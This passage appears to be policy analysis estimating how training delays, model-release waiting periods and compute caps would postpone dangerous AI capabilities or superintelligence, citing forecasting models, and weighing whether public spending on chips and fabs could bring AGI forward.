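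Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, tested the delay in a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the next training run should start with a better recipe.

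The same group's work suggests much larger effects from other restrictions.

| Restriction | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Labs wait 14 days before each new model helps with research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| Labs wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |
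| Labs spend at most 15 percent of their compute on making models more capable | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve their successors. The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which calls it rough. In its example, a lab spends 64 percent of its compute on making models more capable, and the cap divides that compute by about four. Berg and Ho used a completely different method and found that multiplying compute by four or five was worth about a year. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the 64 percent is not a real lab's figure.

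The estimate also depends on the endpoint chosen. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by twice as long. Starting one training run late delays superintelligence by less than a tenth of the run's own delay. If speedups work the same way in the model, a state that paid to start one run six weeks earlier would bring superintelligence forward by only a few days, while one that permanently gave researchers more chips could bring it forward much more.

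These numbers should be treated with caution, because the model failed badly within three months. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based on METR's latest report, that AI was providing that speed-up at Anthropic, although METR's own range was wide. They now expect AI systems that can replace all of a lab's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

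If AGI arrives well before the mid-2030s, a state that starts spending in 2027 can buy only the chips that suppliers already plan to make, and ordering a new fab would not bring that date forward. If AGI takes until the mid-2030s, there is time to build the fab, train people to make the mirrors for its lithography machines and connect new power stations. Public money could then bring AGI forward by months instead of days.
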